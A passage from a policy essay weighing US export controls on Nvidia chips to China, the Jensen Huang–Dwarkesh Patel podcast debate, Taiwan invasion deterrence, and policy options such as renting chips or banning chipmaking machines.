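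TSMC's limited capacity could make chip sales to China more effective at narrowing the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objects that every chip Nvidia makes for China is one it does not make for America. For someone who wants a narrower gap, this is an advantage, because each sale increases China's supply and reduces America's. But the January 2026 rule forbids sales that take capacity away from American customers, and it is hard to imagine Congress removing that condition.

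### Jensen Huang against Dwarkesh Patel

Huang's public case for sales, which has little to do with Taiwan, is that China will have powerful AI whatever Washington does. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Jensen Huang* (April 2026), he said that China makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips, has half of the world's AI researchers, and has so much spare electricity that it can make up for slow chips by using more of them. He also claimed that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

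Huang would therefore rather have Chinese developers build their models for Nvidia's chips. Many of those models are free to download and will spread to other countries, where they will run best on whatever hardware their developers used. If Nvidia stays out of China, Huawei gets the world's second-largest computing market to itself and can later compete everywhere else. Huang still wants American companies to get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. He wants American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other to prevent dangerous uses of AI, and he warned against turning China into an enemy.

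Patel said he was arguing the other side as devil's advocate. He cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He argued that every additional chip would help China train better models and run more copies of them, and that a million AI hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. He doubted that sales would tie China to American technology, since sales of Teslas and iPhones there had not stopped Chinese companies from making successful cars and phones of their own.

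Patel also asked how Huang could say both that Nvidia's chips were much better than Huawei's and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei, but they would still end up with worse chips and less AI than if they could buy from Nvidia. Patel pressed Huang several times to count China's additional AI as a drawback of selling, and each time Huang answered that losing the market would harm Nvidia and America.

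Most commentators thought Patel won. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, found Patel's case coherent, though it relied on many assumptions. Smith asked why anyone would pay Nvidia's prices if many old, cheap chips worked as well. Mowshowitz expected Beijing to protect Huawei as soon as Nvidia's sales threatened it, so America would gain no lasting hold on the market. Nvidia's experience during the rest of 2026 mostly matched this prediction.

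ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* also judged that Patel won the debate, but suggested that exports of chipmaking machines mattered more than the chip exports the two men were arguing about. It said that Chinese factories could not make even their current number of AI chips without foreign machines, and that the Trump administration had done almost nothing to tighten restrictions on those machines.

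A reader of Mowshowitz's article suggested that Huang had Thompson's argument in mind but could hardly say so in public. If so, Huang's public claim that China can replace Nvidia's chips by using more of its own undercuts that argument, because China would then lose little AI capability if the factories in Taiwan stopped. Thompson's remedy works only if Nvidia's chips are hard to replace, as Patel argued.

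Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China. The H20 ban of 2025 made it write off $5.5 billion in inventory and, by Huang's estimate, lose $15 billion in sales. The American government has a smaller interest because, according to Lilly in *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*, it takes a quarter of the revenue from chips sold to China.

Anthropic benefits from the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Huang hinted at this when he asked Patel why one part of the AI industry should lose a market so that another part can benefit, and why Patel was so concerned with "that one company". Mowshowitz replies that the same reasoning applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Mowshowitz owns shares in Nvidia, so his opposition to the sales is not self-serving.

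### What near-parity would bring

If Washington allowed China to buy enough chips, or let Huawei make enough at TSMC, for Chinese developers to almost catch up, China would have little American lead left to reduce. But American developers would have less room for caution. In the racing model, the leader's level of safety falls towards zero as its lead disappears. Better relations with China would help only while some lead remained.

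Selling chips to China would also give its armed forces better AI. ChinaTalk mentions that researchers have found the Chinese military's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware publicly available online, and that Chinese hackers have broken into American power grids, ports and pipelines. It doubts Huang's idea of a dialogue would work, because the hacking truce Obama negotiated with Xi lasted, by its estimate, maybe three months.

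Smith says that American AI could help balance China's superiority in making physical weapons such as drones. If he is right, China would be stronger overall if the two countries had equal AI. It might then have no reason to fear American AI, but it would have better odds in an invasion of Taiwan, and the political gain P would count for more. ChinaTalk argues that cyberattacks are less of a concern. Armies can protect themselves by disconnecting important networks, so a lead in hacking doesn't last long.

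If China could buy the chips, two countries could misuse the most advanced AI or lose control of it. If each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 per cent. Under chip controls the second risk remains, but it arrives some months later, when China reaches the same level, and others can use that time to prepare. Anthropic held Mythos back for about a month while American companies used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Those companies would not have had that month if a Chinese developer had built a similar model at the same time.

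The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Supporters of parity can cite this, but the two arsenals were far from equal for much of that time. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy was still afraid to attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence depends on having weapons that survive a surprise attack. A country can have enough of those without having as many weapons as its rival.

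By that standard, China only needs AI good enough to protect its nuclear forces and their communications, which it may have even if it is moderately behind. Equal AI might not deter anyone by itself, because a model running in a data centre is easier to disable than a missile on a submarine.

The Cold War also shows the limits of deterrence. North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test. The political scientist Glenn Snyder later argued that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller wars more likely, because each side trusts the other not to let them grow. Beijing might see a war over Taiwan as one of those smaller wars. A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that great powers are most likely to fight when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading country. Neither was writing about AI, but their arguments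 are reasons not to assume that equality would be safe.

### Between a ban and free sale

Washington has several options besides strict controls and unlimited sales. Some would mainly increase what China would lose by attacking, and others would reduce what it could gain.

| Policy | Cost of an attack to China | Gain to China from an attack | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell older generations of chips | Slightly higher, if Beijing lets the chips in | Slightly lower | Narrows a little, then widens again |
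| Rent out chips that Washington can cut off | Higher until a cut-off | Lower until a cut-off | 5:1 or 3:1 in 2030, by Rhodium's estimates |
| Sell chips freely but ban chipmaking machines | Much higher, if China trusts the supply | Lower while sales last, higher if they stop | Narrows, then depends on Washington |
| Move production out of Taiwan before the lead grows | About the same, or lower if fewer countries would defend Taiwan | Much lower, because American AI would survive | Unchanged by the move itself |

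Selling older chips would reassure Beijing more if Washington followed a fixed rule. Congress could, for example, allow the export of any chip three years after its release. Beijing could rely on that more than on Trump's remark to Fox News or on licences that officials review case by case. The lag would still matter, because Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as powerful as the H200 by the measure the export rules use, and newer chips are on the way.

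Renting chips makes China dependent, because an attack would end its access at once. But if Washington cut off access during a crisis over Taiwan, China would no longer have that access to lose, just when the United States most needed to deter it. The rule of November 2026 has made such a cut-off easier to imagine. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting enough of them to Chinese companies.

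Thompson would allow chip sales to China and ban sales of chipmaking equipment. He told Huang in 2025 that restricting chips while supplying the equipment was "precisely backwards". Smith says hardly anyone in the American debate disputes the ban on the most advanced machines. The MATCH Act, which Congress is considering, would apply the restrictions to all of China instead of to named companies. It would also cover the servicing of machines already there and give allies a deadline to join.

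With fewer machines, Chinese companies would make fewer and worse chips, so foreign chips would be worth more to them. If that raised G from 20 to 40 while C stayed at 10, China's loss of chip supplies in an attack would be 40 instead of 24 when p is 0.8. But if Washington later banned chips as well as machines, that would be the most dangerous policy by Thompson's reasoning. At present Congress seems more likely to ban machine sales than to allow chip sales.

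A great advantage of moving production out of Taiwan is that it does not depend on Beijing's trust. If American companies could get enough chips from Arizona and elsewhere, destroying TSMC's Taiwanese factories would no longer stop American AI. In the worked example, cutting a strike's chance of success from 60 to 45 per cent was enough to make the strike not worthwhile.

TSMC and Amkor do not expect their main packaging plants in Arizona to be ready until about 2029, so Washington would have to avoid opening up a much larger lead before then. People who expect decisive AI in 2027 or 2028 will find that unacceptable. For anyone who expects it later, selling older chips makes more sense as a temporary measure than as a way to make China dependent, because the sales would only have to keep the gap from growing too fast for a few years. Even that would require Beijing to let the chips in.
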